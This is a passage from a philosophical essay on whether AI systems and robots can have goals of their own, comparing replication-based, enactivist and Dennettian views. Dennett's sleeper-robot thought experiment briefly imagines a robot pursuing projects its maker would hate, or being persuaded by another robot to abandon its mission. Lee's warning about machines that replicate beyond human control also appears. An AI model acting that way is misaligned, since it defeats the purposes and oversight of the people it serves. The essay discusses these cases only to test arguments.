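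Lee's 2023 talk offered some support for that claim. In a coordination game, two players do best by making the same choice, and Lee suspects that language evolved from games of this kind. He argued that AI can't take part because it isn't alive and so has no utility function (a measure of what is good for it) that serves its own interests. But two learning programs can learn to match their choices if a programmer gives them a point each time they do. Lee would presumably say that the points do the programs no good. He may be right, but he would be assuming that only living things have interests, which is what he needs to prove.

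### Brain, organism or genes

If a computer is a surrogate for people because it does not replicate itself, then the brain should be a surrogate for genes, since it does not replicate itself either. Human goals would then be as derived as a robot's. Dennett starts from the same evolutionary premise but reaches the opposite conclusion about machines.

Lee can't show that brains have goals by calling them agents in the economists' sense, because such an agent need not have interests of its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts human employees, who have their own desires, with AI systems, which go wrong only because their designers fail to specify the right reward. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that an agent with exactly the same incentives as its principal can still act against the principal's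 wishes if the two have different information. Lee can therefore call AI an agent in this sense without attributing goals to it.

Economists who apply the theory to evolution give the individual goals. In a model by Rayo and Becker, a person's sole objective is her own happiness, and natural selection shapes what makes her happy. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) also models natural selection as choosing a person's utility function while the person chooses the actions, which implies that people give up offspring for other goods. Lee says that learning resolves a conflict of interests between the brain and the genes, which makes sense only if the brain has interests. But a reinforcement learner also fits the economists' description, since engineers choose its reward function and it chooses the actions, so if this arrangement gives the brain its own goals, replication isn't the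 reason.

Lee could say that agency really belongs to the genes, which do get copied. People would then be surrogates themselves, and a robot working for them would be the surrogate of a surrogate. Although he told his podcast host "you're your brain", he can't easily say that agency belongs to the brain, because he holds that the brain can't replicate itself.

The organism is a better candidate for the agent. In the philosopher Samir Okasha's view, as summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, treating something as an agent in biology requires "unity of purpose", which organisms generally have and genes and groups generally lack. If the organism is the agent, its brain doesn't have to reproduce separately, any more than its hands do. This also fits Lee's view of future machines. He is willing to credit the intelligence that controls a self-replicating machine, and that controller could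 be just one part of the machine. However, many organisms never reproduce, which is a problem for this reading.

### Mules, worker ants, childless people and viruses

Mules are sterile but good at solving problems. *Comparing and Contrasting Knowledge on Mules and Hinnies* (McLean, Varnum and colleagues, 2019) cites cognitive tests in which mules did better than horses, donkeys and dogs. On a strict reading of Lee's definition, a mule has no intelligence, because nothing it does can lead to its own replication.

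Definitions of life that require reproduction face the same objection, and *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* (Chodasewicz, 2013) examines several replies. One compares a mule to a broken television that does everything except show a picture. This comparison would help Lee very little, because a thirsty mule looks for water as competently as a horse does. Chodasewicz's own reply is that evolution happens to populations rather than individuals, and natural selection requires some individuals to leave fewer offspring than others. A mule shares its genes with horses and donkeys that can breed, so it belongs to an evolving gene pool.

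Lee could adopt this reply, and some of his wording supports it. He says true intelligence should promote the replication of "the genes responsible for its creation", which doesn't require the individual to have young. A sterile worker ant meets this standard by helping to raise the queen's offspring, which carry many of the same genes. A mule that helps no relatives doesn't meet it, and counts only because of its lineage.

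People who choose not to have children are harder for Lee to account for than people who die before having any. The early deaths are no problem, because he says that delegation to brains benefits genes only on average. But a couple might plan their lives carefully to avoid ever having children. The better they plan, the less their planning helps their genes replicate, so by Lee's standard good planning makes them less intelligent. Their lineage explains how they became able to plan, but not what makes staying childless their own goal, and it doesn't seem to be anyone else's.

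Viruses raise the opposite problem, because they replicate in enormous numbers but don't maintain themselves. Lee places them in a grey area between living and dead. He could exclude them for needing a host cell, but *What is life?* points out that many animals also need a mate to reproduce. *The social life of viruses* also questions the assumption that proper reproduction means an individual reproducing without help.

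Lineage alone would also be too broad a criterion. Chodasewicz notes that populations produce artefacts, which are not alive, so he adds a further requirement, probably self-maintenance. Lee takes a similar approach, saying that life replicates at the level of cells and "not necessarily at the whole organism level". This includes the mule, whose cells keep dividing, but those divisions never make another mule, and in an adult they mostly replace worn-out cells. Lee calls self-repair another grey area and says he could easily extend his argument to include it. That would solve the problem of the mule, but a machine could then qualify without reproducing.

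### Why copying software would not count

People can copy a program in seconds, so Lee needs a reason to count only physical reproduction. The distinction in *Viroids and Viroid-like Circular RNAs* between replicators, such as genomes, and reproducers, such as cells, might help. A replicator carries the information needed to copy it but depends on reproducers for energy and building blocks. A cell that divides also passes on part of its physical substance. A program resembles a replicator, because something else has to supply the computer and the electricity. But genes are also replicators, and Lee makes them the principal.

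Lee might instead appeal to wear and tear. He says that a self-replicating machine would face the same basic problems as other forms of life, because its parts would break down and it would constantly need energy. A computer file doesn't have these needs, though the computer that runs it does. But machines that never reproduce also wear out, so this is a better argument for the importance of self-repair than of reproduction.

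His best reply is that people generally decide which programs to copy and which to delete, so programs spread by being useful to people. A machine that gathered materials and built copies of itself could spread even if nobody wanted it. That would explain Lee's warning that people who want to remain the principal should not create machines that can reproduce without human intervention. The warning is sensible, but it applies equally to a program that copies itself onto other people's computers. Control over reproduction also doesn't settle whose goals a system has, since a cow's thirst is its own even though dairy farmers decide which cows breed.

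Reproduction wouldn't immediately change a machine's goals, either. Suppose the Hamburg engineers gave their charging robot a workshop where it could build copies of itself with the same reward function. Every copy would still be rewarded for docking, because the engineers wanted a robot that docks. Lee could reply that, given copying errors, selection would eventually favour reward functions that led robots to find parts and build more robots, whatever the engineers wanted. This could well happen, but it would take generations. Copying itself wouldn't change the first robot's goals, so if they were borrowed before, they would still be borrowed afterwards.

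## The view that only self-maintaining living things are agents

Some writers base agency on self-maintenance, and many of them call themselves enactivists. They hold that a system has goals of its own if it continually makes and repairs itself and acts in ways that keep this going. A mule, a worker ant and a person who never has children are all agents on this view, because they maintain their own bodies. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, places these writers at the strict end of current views about AI, opposite people who judge agency by behaviour.

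### From Kant to autopoiesis

The idea goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, who called organisms "natural purposes" in his *Critique of Judgment* (1790). The parts of a watch move one another, but a watchmaker has to make them, whereas a tree grows its own leaves and the leaves feed the tree. Kant thought people can't understand such a thing without treating it as having a purpose, but he didn't claim to know that nature really contains purposes.

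According to the biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, this way of thinking guided several branches of biology until the successes of chemistry and then molecular biology persuaded most biologists to stop talking about purpose. They say cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and animals, helped revive it from the 1940s, as did research on physical systems that keep their structure only while energy flows through them. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. An autopoietic system produces its own components, including the boundary that holds them together.

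### How a cell keeps itself going

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger 2023) uses a free-living cell, such as a bacterium, to show what self-making involves. The cell's metabolism turns food into proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. A new protein is a loose chain that works only once it has folded into the right shape, and it folds properly only in the right chemical conditions. The membrane, which the cell builds from fats and proteins, keeps those conditions steady by controlling what enters and leaves. The metabolism, in turn, needs folded proteins to speed up its reactions and nutrients that come in through the membrane. The cell repairs itself mostly through the same process, making new proteins as old ones wear out.

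Philosophers of biology call this pattern closure of constraints. A constraint channels a process, as a riverbank channels water. An enzyme makes some reactions much faster than others, and a membrane stops molecules from drifting away. The constraints are closed if each depends on at least one other for its production and helps produce at least one other. Only the production of constraints is closed. The cell must still take in food and expel waste, and it dies if its energy supply stops.

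A candle flame also sustains itself for a while, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Jaeger thinks organisms do more than flames, because they use energy to build the structures that channel that energy, whereas a flame doesn't make its own wick. Computers don't build such structures either. A processor doesn't make transistors, and even a program full of feedback loops runs under rules and on hardware that it didn't produce.

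### The three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this account of life into a test for agency. They expected most people to accept that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. From this description they drew the conditions of individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. An observer can group a desk, a lamp and a pen into a "workplace", but nothing about these objects makes them one thing. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's boundary can't depend on an observer, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer to mark it off, and so on. A cell avoids this regress by building its own membrane. However, the regress shows only that some agents, not necessarily all, must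 have boundaries that nobody drew for them, so it can't by itself rule out robots as agents.

Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be a source of what happens between it and its environment, which is harder to define than it sounds. Asking who supplies the energy doesn't work, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and still controls where it goes. Asking which changes statistically predict the others doesn't work well either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow almost the same path, so measurements of the descent would barely tell them apart. Barandiaran and colleagues' answer is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other. In slightly simplified notation:

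dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the rate of change on each side depends on both states. The third breaks the symmetry because, for a limited time, the agent's own state changes p, which stands for some of the conditions in Q. For example, a diver on the edge of a cliff is interacting with solid ground. Her muscles contract (a change in S) and push her into the air (a change in p), and she then falls as anyone would.

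Normativity requires that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A planet doesn't meet this requirement, because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. In Parkinson's disease, a patient's body produces the tremor, but the tremor isn't directed at any aim of hers, so Barandiaran and colleagues don't count it as an action. Conversely, when a cat warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own standard, but the mother is the one acting.

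Near its start, the paper asks whether a Khepera, the robot model used in the Lausanne experiment, is an agent just because it can move around an arena. The verdict on the bacterium below is the paper's, and the other two verdicts apply the same conditions.

| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes: it makes its own parts and membrane | Yes: it powers and steers its swimming | Yes: it starves if it doesn't find food |
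| Thermostat | No: a factory made it, and it replaces none of its parts | Partly: it switches the heating on and off | No: the householder chooses the temperature, and a cold house does it no harm |
| Lausanne robot | No: it makes none of its parts, and people have to decide whether the computer that held its battery reading is one of them | Largely: its network steers it, and changes course as the battery reading falls | No: the experimenters chose the score, and running flat did no damage |

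The robot does best on asymmetry, the condition most closely tied to behaviour. It fails the other two conditions because of the way it exists, so better steering wouldn't help it meet them.

### A standard that nobody assigns

Engineers decide what counts as success for a robot, but enactivists think that what counts as success for a bacterium follows from its precariousness. Its proteins and membrane are always breaking down, and it continues to exist only because its own activity replaces them. Some events, such as finding sugar, let that activity continue, while others, such as absorbing a poison, stop it. These effects depend on how the bacterium works, since a substance that feeds one species can kill another, and they would be the same if nobody took an interest in the bacterium. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that there is something it ought to do "for itself". They quote the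 philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, extends the same reasoning from protocells, the simple forerunners of living cells, to human autonomy. In his account, goals play the role that equilibria play in physics. A marble in a bowl settles at the bottom, whereas an organism in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead.

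Sugar keeps a bacterium going, and this fact doesn't depend on an observer. It is harder to get from "this keeps it going" to "it ought to do this". Melting wax keeps a flame going, but few people would say that the flame has failed when it goes out. Enactivists can answer that a cell, unlike a flame, detects threats and adjusts to them, and that it makes sense to talk about mistakes where something corrects them. This is a good answer, but a thermostat also detects deviations and corrects them. Regulation seems to make success and failure possible, while precariousness is supposed to determine whose success or failure it is.

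### Verdicts on artificial systems

Jaeger denies that AI systems are agents mainly because their goals come from outside. A cell keeps itself alive, and "nobody told it to do so". A language model completes text because programmers gave it that task, however broad. He adds that engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware, while a cell has no such division between software and hardware. The enzymes that read its DNA are themselves made by reading DNA. He also thinks that algorithms can deal only with well-defined problems, because everything reaches them as data in a set format, whereas organisms first have to work out which problems matter.

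Later test results have weakened that last argument. In 2023 Jaeger listed common sense and coping with ambiguity among the things algorithms can't do, and he called superintelligence a myth. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) agree with him that language models are not agents, but they report in *Transforming Agency* that models have passed common-sense tests that researchers designed to be especially hard for them. Jaeger's case is stronger without this argument, because a theory about what makes a goal one's own doesn't need to set a limit on what algorithms can do.

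Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models. On individuality, they find it hard to say what the system is. It could be the text the model is working on, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it computes. None of these makes or maintains itself. On normativity, engineers chose the error measure used to train the model, and a bad answer doesn't endanger the model.

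The result on asymmetry is mixed. A bare language model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and afterwards it keeps no trace of the exchange except the text itself. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes to himself. But each word a model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model partly sets the course of its own processing. Adding memory, planning and software tools lets it do this to a greater extent.

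Barandiaran and Almendros also offer as evidence the claim that models never notice their mistakes unless someone asks them to check. This doesn't fit well with their description of newer "reasoning" models, which are trained to evaluate their own work and often correct themselves partway through a problem. They could reply that the standard these models use still comes from training. That would save their conclusion, but it would also mean that noticing mistakes isn't a good test of whether a system has its own norms.

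In one sense, a language model's survival depends on what it does, because companies withdraw models that people don't find useful. Enactivists wouldn't call this self-maintenance, since the company does the maintaining. Newborn babies also depend on other people for almost everything, but a baby's own body turns milk into new tissue.

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, but they don't think the models are trivial. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". The texts it learned from express human purposes, so its answers have the structure of purposeful writing. Conversations with it can also change how people form their own intentions.

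Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency, and that any agency they seem to have belongs to their makers. They hold that only cells can show minimal agency. They exclude viruses, which can do nothing without a host cell, and ecosystems, which contain agents but are not agents themselves. They ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge if the system's action had succeeded, and they point out that a machine couldn't generate its own hardware. These points resemble the conditions of normativity and individuality, but Soto and Sonnenschein also appeal to the history and material of living things, which most of the others don't rely on.

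In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, the physiologists Denis and Raymond Noble (2025) consider a more demanding capacity, responsibility. They argue that only biological agents can bear it, because organisms harness chance. In the immune system, for example, some cells mutate their antibody genes at a very high rate during an infection, and the body multiplies the cells whose antibodies fit best. The Nobles find similar processes at every level, from the channels in cell membranes to social life, and say that choice in living things resembles poker more than chess. They think algorithms can't reproduce this kind of choice, even with randomness added.

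The genetic algorithm in Lausanne also harnessed chance. Noble and Noble could object that it did so at only one level, but it is hard to see why using chance at more levels would make a system more responsible. Bacteria also exploit random mutations, and nobody holds them morally responsible. A machine without moral responsibility could still be an agent in the minimal sense. Fourie makes the related point that a system's actions can have legal consequences even if the system falls far short of moral agency.

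### Organisms before genes

Most of this camp rejects the gene-centred view, as Kevin Mitchell does, and locates agency in the whole organism. Barandiaran and colleagues say their model of the cell explains norms without reducing agency to the "selfishness" of a replicating molecule. Jaeger objects to the phrase "genetic program" because DNA does nothing unless a cell is already there to read it, and the final shape of a protein depends partly on conditions in the cell that the DNA doesn't specify. Soto and Sonnenschein complain that talk of programs cast organisms as passive recipients of instructions. Denis Noble has long been a prominent critic of the gene-centred view.

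If this view is right, there is no reason to worry that a brain's goals belong to its genes. Genes are among the parts that a cell copies and repairs, and the cell's goals belong to them no more than to its membrane. Evolution explains how an animal came to maintain itself as it does, but the animal's goals are its own because it is maintaining itself now.

### History and material

Soto and Sonnenschein give history a larger role. They argue that flames form spontaneously whenever conditions are right, whereas every organism comes from an earlier organism, along an evolutionary path that could easily have gone differently. This is true of everything alive today, but the first cells did not come from earlier cells. Either they were not agents, even though they maintained themselves, or an agent doesn't need ancestors of its own kind. Soto and Sonnenschein could say that life began and acquired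 its history gradually, but then it isn't clear why a line of machines couldn't acquire one too.

Soto and Sonnenschein argue that agency is "inevitably inseparable" from its natural material. People can make a hammer from various materials as long as it still hammers, they say, but nobody can separate what an organism does from the DNA, proteins and membranes that do it. Even if this holds for every agent that exists, it doesn't follow that it holds for every possible agent. A natural heart can't pump without muscle, yet surgeons have implanted mechanical pumps that move blood. Soto and Sonnenschein need a reason to think that agency, unlike pumping, depends on a particular material, and the hammer comparison doesn't provide one, so their requirement is closer to an assumption than to a result.

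Others in the camp disagree. According to Jaeger, living matter differs from non-living matter in its organisation, not its composition. Barandiaran and colleagues write that the organisation they define "is not restricted to living organisms".

A weaker claim about material is easier to defend, namely that closure of constraints needs materials that can produce one another under the same conditions. The molecules in a cell do this, but the steel and silicon in a robot don't. This is a serious obstacle to building a self-maintaining machine from present-day parts, but whether other materials would work is a question for chemists and engineers.

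### Self-sacrifice

A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because the barbed sting tears out of her body. If the primary goal of any organism is to stay alive, as Jaeger holds, stinging looks like a mistake. He says in a footnote that inclusive fitness explains most such cases, since the animal dies for the benefit of its offspring, its relatives or others of its species. This explains why stinging evolved, but inclusive fitness measures success in passing on genes, which is the standard this camp wanted to do without. If the bee stings because stinging helps copies of her genes, her goal doesn't come from her own self-maintenance.

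It might be better to treat the whole colony as the self-maintaining system. A colony keeps its nest warm, replaces lost workers and defends its stores, so a bee that dies defending it resembles a skin cell that the body sheds. But then the bee isn't the agent, which is an odd conclusion about an animal that can find flowers and fly home by herself.

This reply also doesn't account for DiFrisco and Gawne's example of the male *Antechinus*, which dies from mating and has no colony. Jaeger could point out that organisms, as he describes them, must pass their organisation on to offspring to evolve, so perhaps it is the lineage that maintains itself. But that makes reproduction part of the standard again, so the mule is again a problem.

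### Goals unrelated to survival

People do crosswords, which has nothing to do with survival, and go on hunger strikes, which threaten it. In a footnote, Jaeger mentions suicide and stresses how much effort it takes to overcome the instinct to live. That effort shows the instinct is strong but doesn't explain where the opposing goal comes from.

Barandiaran and Almendros give a fuller answer, arguing that a person's habits form a second self-maintaining system on top of the body. A habit lasts only if the person keeps repeating it, and habits support one another, as reading, arguing and writing do for an academic. Together they form an identity, which the person has to maintain through action. Their example is a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right because being a philosopher matters to him. A hunger striker might similarly be maintaining an identity as a campaigner while harming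 the body.

Appealing to identity explains the hunger strike better than the crossword. Someone who does one crossword on a train and never does another is hardly maintaining an identity. Other people try to change their identity, like a gang member who leaves for a quiet life. Barandiaran and Almendros say that an identity is always developing, so they could count leaving the gang as part of that development. But if any goal can count as maintaining an identity, the theory no longer explains why people have the goals they do.

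The appeal to habits also weakens the case against machines. Habits don't manufacture a body, so if a network of self-sustaining habits is enough for having goals, a robot without a metabolism might have goals. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions include no explicit requirement to be alive, and argues that the enactivist approach can make sense of autonomous agency in systems that merely include humans, such as groups or people combined with machines. An enactivist who wants to exclude robots could insist that habits count only in a living body, but would need a separate argument for that.

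Social norms add a further difficulty, because people follow rules they did not invent, such as lowering their voices in a library. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a norm can originate outside an individual, provided that the individual internalises it, acts on it, and is affected by succeeding or failing at it. A learning robot fits much of this description, since engineers give it a goal, it acts on that goal, and it changes in response to success and failure. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) also starts from the three conditions but studies human action through the situations in which it takes place. This approach leads McGann to ask whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something people ascribe to them.

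### Whether needing upkeep explains having goals

Needing something is different from aiming at it. A patient under a general anaesthetic needs oxygen but isn't trying to get any. Enactivists accept this, which is why they require interactional asymmetry as well as normativity. But their account must also connect the two, so that the bacterium swims towards sugar because it needs sugar.

Barandiaran and colleagues specify in their table a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, so that how well its metabolism is working affects where it goes. Much of the steering in *Escherichia coli*, the best-studied bacterium, doesn't depend on metabolism in this way. Receptors on its surface detect a chemical, and the cell compares the present level with the level a few seconds earlier. If the level is rising, the cell changes direction less often. It will swim towards some chemicals it can't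 use as food, as long as they fit the receptors.

When *E. coli* swims this way, its need for energy explains why sugar is good for it, and its receptors explain why it goes where it does. Natural selection connects the two, because bacteria with receptors for useful chemicals left more descendants. Enactivists can require a direct connection through metabolism, but then much of what *E. coli* does may not count as agency. Or they can accept the indirect connection through natural selection, which gives evolution a larger role in explaining goals than most of them want.

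It is also doubtful that having a goal requires a need for upkeep. Suppose a woman woke up with a body that could not starve, age or suffer injury. She would no longer need to eat, but she would presumably still want to see her daughter. An enactivist could reply that she formed this wish while she was still vulnerable, but her past vulnerability wouldn't explain what makes the wish hers now. Alternatively, her identity as a mother might still be precarious even though her body isn't, but then her goal would again come from habits rather than metabolism.

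### Present machines and possible machines

If self-maintenance is the criterion for agency, it is hard to dispute that present-day computers and robots fail it. People who hold this view disagree about whether any machine could meet it.

Jaeger holds that no purely algorithmic system could be an agent, even in a robot's body. He accepts that programs can imitate self-production, and mathematicians have known since John von Neumann's work how to design patterns on a grid that build copies of themselves. But a simulated cell uses no sugar, and the computer keeps running whether the simulated cell lives or dies. This is a good reason to think that simulating self-maintenance is different from doing it. That reason doesn't apply to a machine that made its own physical parts, even if a digital chip controlled some of the work. Jaeger seems to leave room for a machine like this, since he says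 that artificial agency would require radically new materials and architectures, and predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

Noble and Noble say that a machine could become a responsible agent if it harnessed chance at every scale, as organisms do. They think the distinction between living and artificial would then disappear, and they want governments to regulate research that might accidentally create such a machine. Barandiaran and colleagues treat the creation of artificial agents as a research aim, and some engineers have begun to explore machines with bodily needs. Only Soto and Sonnenschein's appeal to material would exclude every machine regardless of how it worked, but they conclude that machine agency is unlikely rather than impossible.

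## The view that evolved brains have derived purposes too

Dennett agrees with critics of machine agency that what a device is for depends on the purposes of its designers and users. But he thinks natural selection determines what a brain is for in much the same way, so if design makes a robot's goals derived, evolution makes human goals derived too. He made this case in an essay that circulated in draft in 1986. Most of the essay concerns intentionality, or what mental states are about, but it also discusses purposes because a state can be mistaken only if it has a function.

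Dennett's essay grew out of a 1985 discussion with the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Dennett proposed starting with a very simple case of error, the coin tester in a vending machine. Fodor called the case irrelevant because he agreed with Searle that artefacts have only the meaning people give them. Dennett, who had thought Fodor was an ally against Searle, built the essay around that example.

### A coin detector in Panama

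When someone puts a quarter into an American vending machine, the coin tester enters a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs also put the tester into state Q, and it rejects some real quarters. These events obey the laws of physics, so nobody could identify them as mistakes from physics alone. They count as mistakes because the people who make and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

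Dennett then imagines that the machine goes to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas on the same blanks as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish those minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters. The tester goes into the same physical state as before, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

When the change happens depends on how the machine got there. If the owner of the local Pepsi franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is already a correct detection, even if the machine has spent ten years accepting American quarters. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing until someone notices that it is useful. An engineer could not tell which of these was true by examining only the machine.

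Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, explains that he chose the coin tester because nobody would argue about it. Anyone who thinks that human thoughts follow different rules then has to say which feature of human beings makes the rules different. He compares the device with a man called Jones, who looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose someone moves Jones to a planet where a different species looks just like a horse. When Jones sees one of these animals, he might wrongly believe that it is a horse or rightly believe that it is one of the local animals. Many philosophers think there must be a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there need be no such fact about Jones, any more than about the coin tester.

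### The robot that guards a sleeper

In the essay's main thought experiment, someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can get there only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than four hundred years, and the sleeper can't rely on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed installation, like a plant, couldn't move out of the way if somebody decided to build a motorway through it. The sleeper therefore builds a giant robot that carries the capsule and, like an animal, can move away from danger.

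Nobody will be awake to steer the robot, so it has to recognise threats, find fuel and make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, and their robots would compete with this one for energy, water and lubricants. It needs to work out when cooperation is worthwhile and which robots to ally with. It also has to monitor its internal states, and it can report on them. Dennett expects it would do well in a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it.

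The sleeper gave the robot one ultimate purpose, to keep the capsule safe. The robot works out other goals from that one, and some of them may occupy it for a century. It may take up projects the sleeper would have hated. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for some other cause and destroy itself in the process.

On the view Dennett attacks, the robot still has no goals of its own, since it only behaves as if it were planning and deciding, and whatever purpose it has comes from the sleeper. He argues that people who hold this view have to say the same about themselves:

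1. However sophisticated an artefact is, its purposes are only derived, because they go back to the job its maker gave it.
2. Natural selection gave human beings a job too, since it built them, in Dawkins's phrase, as survival machines for genes.
3. Human purposes are therefore only derived as well.

The two cases match in some detail. Genes are too slow to make an animal's decisions, just as the sleeper is in no state to make the robot's. Human beings also take up projects that do their genes no good. To avoid the conclusion that our purposes are derived, one must either admit that the robot could have goals of its own or find a relevant difference between the sleeper and natural selection. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, points out that one attraction of this strategy is its independence from what actual computers can do.

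In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls that he expected some resistance, but was surprised that philosophers dismissed the idea of survival machines as too radical to take seriously. He replies that the biology is not controversial, since biologists agree that evolution tracks the "interests" of genes, though they argue about how important this is. He blames this dismissal on a naive hostility to Darwin in the humanities.

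That is partly fair, because even the biologists who want to put organisms before genes generally accept that selection produced goal-directed animals. But "uncontested" is too strong, because the gene-centred view has critics such as Denis Noble. A philosopher can also accept all of the biology and still deny that it makes anybody's goals derived, and most of the serious objections take this form.

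### No special authority and no deeper fact

Dennett thinks his opponents resist the argument because of its consequences. One is that people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean. The coin tester's state came to mean something else while everything inside the machine stayed the same, and in principle this could happen to a person. Many people find that hard to believe, and Dennett quotes a passage in which the philosopher Saul Kripke voices the opposite intuition, that people surely know directly what they mean by a word like "plus".

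The other consequence is that there is no deeper fact about meaning or purpose beyond the best interpretation. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. If the signal from its eye means "fly", the signal is wrong, but if it means only "small dark moving thing", the signal is right and the mistake happens later. Selection favoured frogs whose signals got them fed, and both readings fit that history. Dennett concludes that when two interpretations are equally well supported, neither is the real one. The same problem arises for goals. An insect that lays its eggs on a car bonnet could be looking for water and failing to find it, or looking for a shiny surface and finding one.

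The computer scientist John McCarthy (1986) wrote to Dennett that examples like the coin tester are misleading because they are so rare. He compared interpretation to codebreaking. A coded message that is much longer than its key almost never has two solutions that both make sense, although McCarthy had found two short messages that did. He expected a reasonably elaborate robot to have only one interpretation too.

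McCarthy is probably right that ambiguity shrinks as behaviour gets richer. If a robot has spent three centuries moving a capsule away from floods and repairing its cooling system, it is hard to interpret the robot's behaviour as anything except protecting the capsule. Dennett can accept this, since he denies only that being right about the robot requires more than having by far the best interpretation. Finding the one correct reading, as in codebreaking, also doesn't settle whose goal it is, because "keep the capsule safe" describes the sleeper's goal and the robot's goal equally well.

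### Purposes from a process that has none

Dennett raises an obvious objection himself. Genes have purposes only as a figure of speech, so how could real human purposes derive from them?

His answer is that genes are the beneficiaries of the design process and natural selection is the designer. Selection doesn't think, but it favours things for one reason and not another. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to push the other eggs out of the nest. It presumably doesn't know why, but there is a good reason to do so, since the other chicks would compete for food. Rouse's *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons* describes a later version of this view, from 2014, in which organisms have reasons for their behaviour long before any of them can represent a reason or give one to others.

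Dennett sees it as an advantage that the chain of purposes ends in something mindless, because if every purpose had to come from an earlier mind with its own purposes, the explanation would never end. He is surely right that an evolutionary account must get minds from something without a mind. But purposes can come from selection without being borrowed from it, just as a child's red hair comes from her parents but is her own.

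*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) identifies four conclusions Dennett might want to draw: that humans lack original intentionality (his term for the intrinsic kind), that humans have only derived intentionality, that the distinction between the two is empty, and that nothing at all has original intentionality. It argues that he fails to establish any of them for thoughts. The four also don't fit together well, since humans can't have only the derived kind if the distinction is empty. The most charitable reading is that Dennett adopts his opponents' distinction to show that it fails on their own terms.

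The paper also points out in a note that even if people are born with some knowledge, genes don't use it. People, by contrast, use books and maps by reading them, and the sleeper needs the robot to recognise fuel.

Another apparent difference is that the sleeper compares designs in advance and picks one, whereas selection can only keep or discard whatever variants turn up. Dennett's 1993 paper treats this as a matter of degree, since some engineers are brilliant, others adopt the first design that occurs to them, and none is guaranteed to find the best one.

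This reply works for skill but less well for wanting. Even a very dull engineer wants the bridge to stay up, and it seemed natural to call the robot's purpose the sleeper's because the sleeper wanted something. Dennett also responds that a maker's intentions don't finally settle what a thing is for, since a craftsman can set out to make a pocket watch and produce a hopeless watch that is a superb paperweight. Yet earlier in the essay he relied on people's intentions to explain why the coin tester detects quarters. If intentions do settle what something is for, then selection, which has none, is a different kind of source of purpose. If they don't, it was never clear that the robot's purposes belonged to the sleeper. Either answer weakens step 1 or step 2 of the argument, but the second also weakens the case against machines.

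### Searle's insistence that thoughts are intrinsic

Searle holds that human thirst is intrinsic even though it evolved. Dennett answers that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than a list on paper, because both get their meaning from the part they play in a larger scheme of purposes. Searle considers the two lists quite different because only the paper one needs a reader.

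*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which applies Searle's ideas to language models, counts intentionality as intrinsic if it doesn't depend on interpretation by anyone outside the system. The paper takes no position on what intrinsic intentionality is made of and allows that it may be physical.

By this definition, human thoughts can be intrinsic whatever their evolutionary history. But the capsule robot's states may be intrinsic too. For four hundred years they guide it towards fuel and away from danger, and nobody reads them or uses them to look anything up. If a brain's history doesn't make its states derived, it is hard to see why the robot's history should.

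Searle has a separate reason to deny that the robot has a mind, since he thinks that running a program is not enough for one. He may be right, but that reason would apply equally to a computer that had assembled itself by chance. Dennett's argument therefore does not affect Searle's main case against machine minds. It undermines only the idea that a machine can't have goals of its own because people built it. Fred Dretske, another of Dennett's targets, was willing to give up that idea, since he believed that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning.

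### Does selection explain anyone's mind?

Nanay objects to the argument on biological grounds. He says that a computer's intentionality is derived because the programmer's work explains it. For human intentionality to be derived from natural selection in the same sense, selection must at least help explain it. But some philosophers of biology deny that selection can explain why any individual has its traits.

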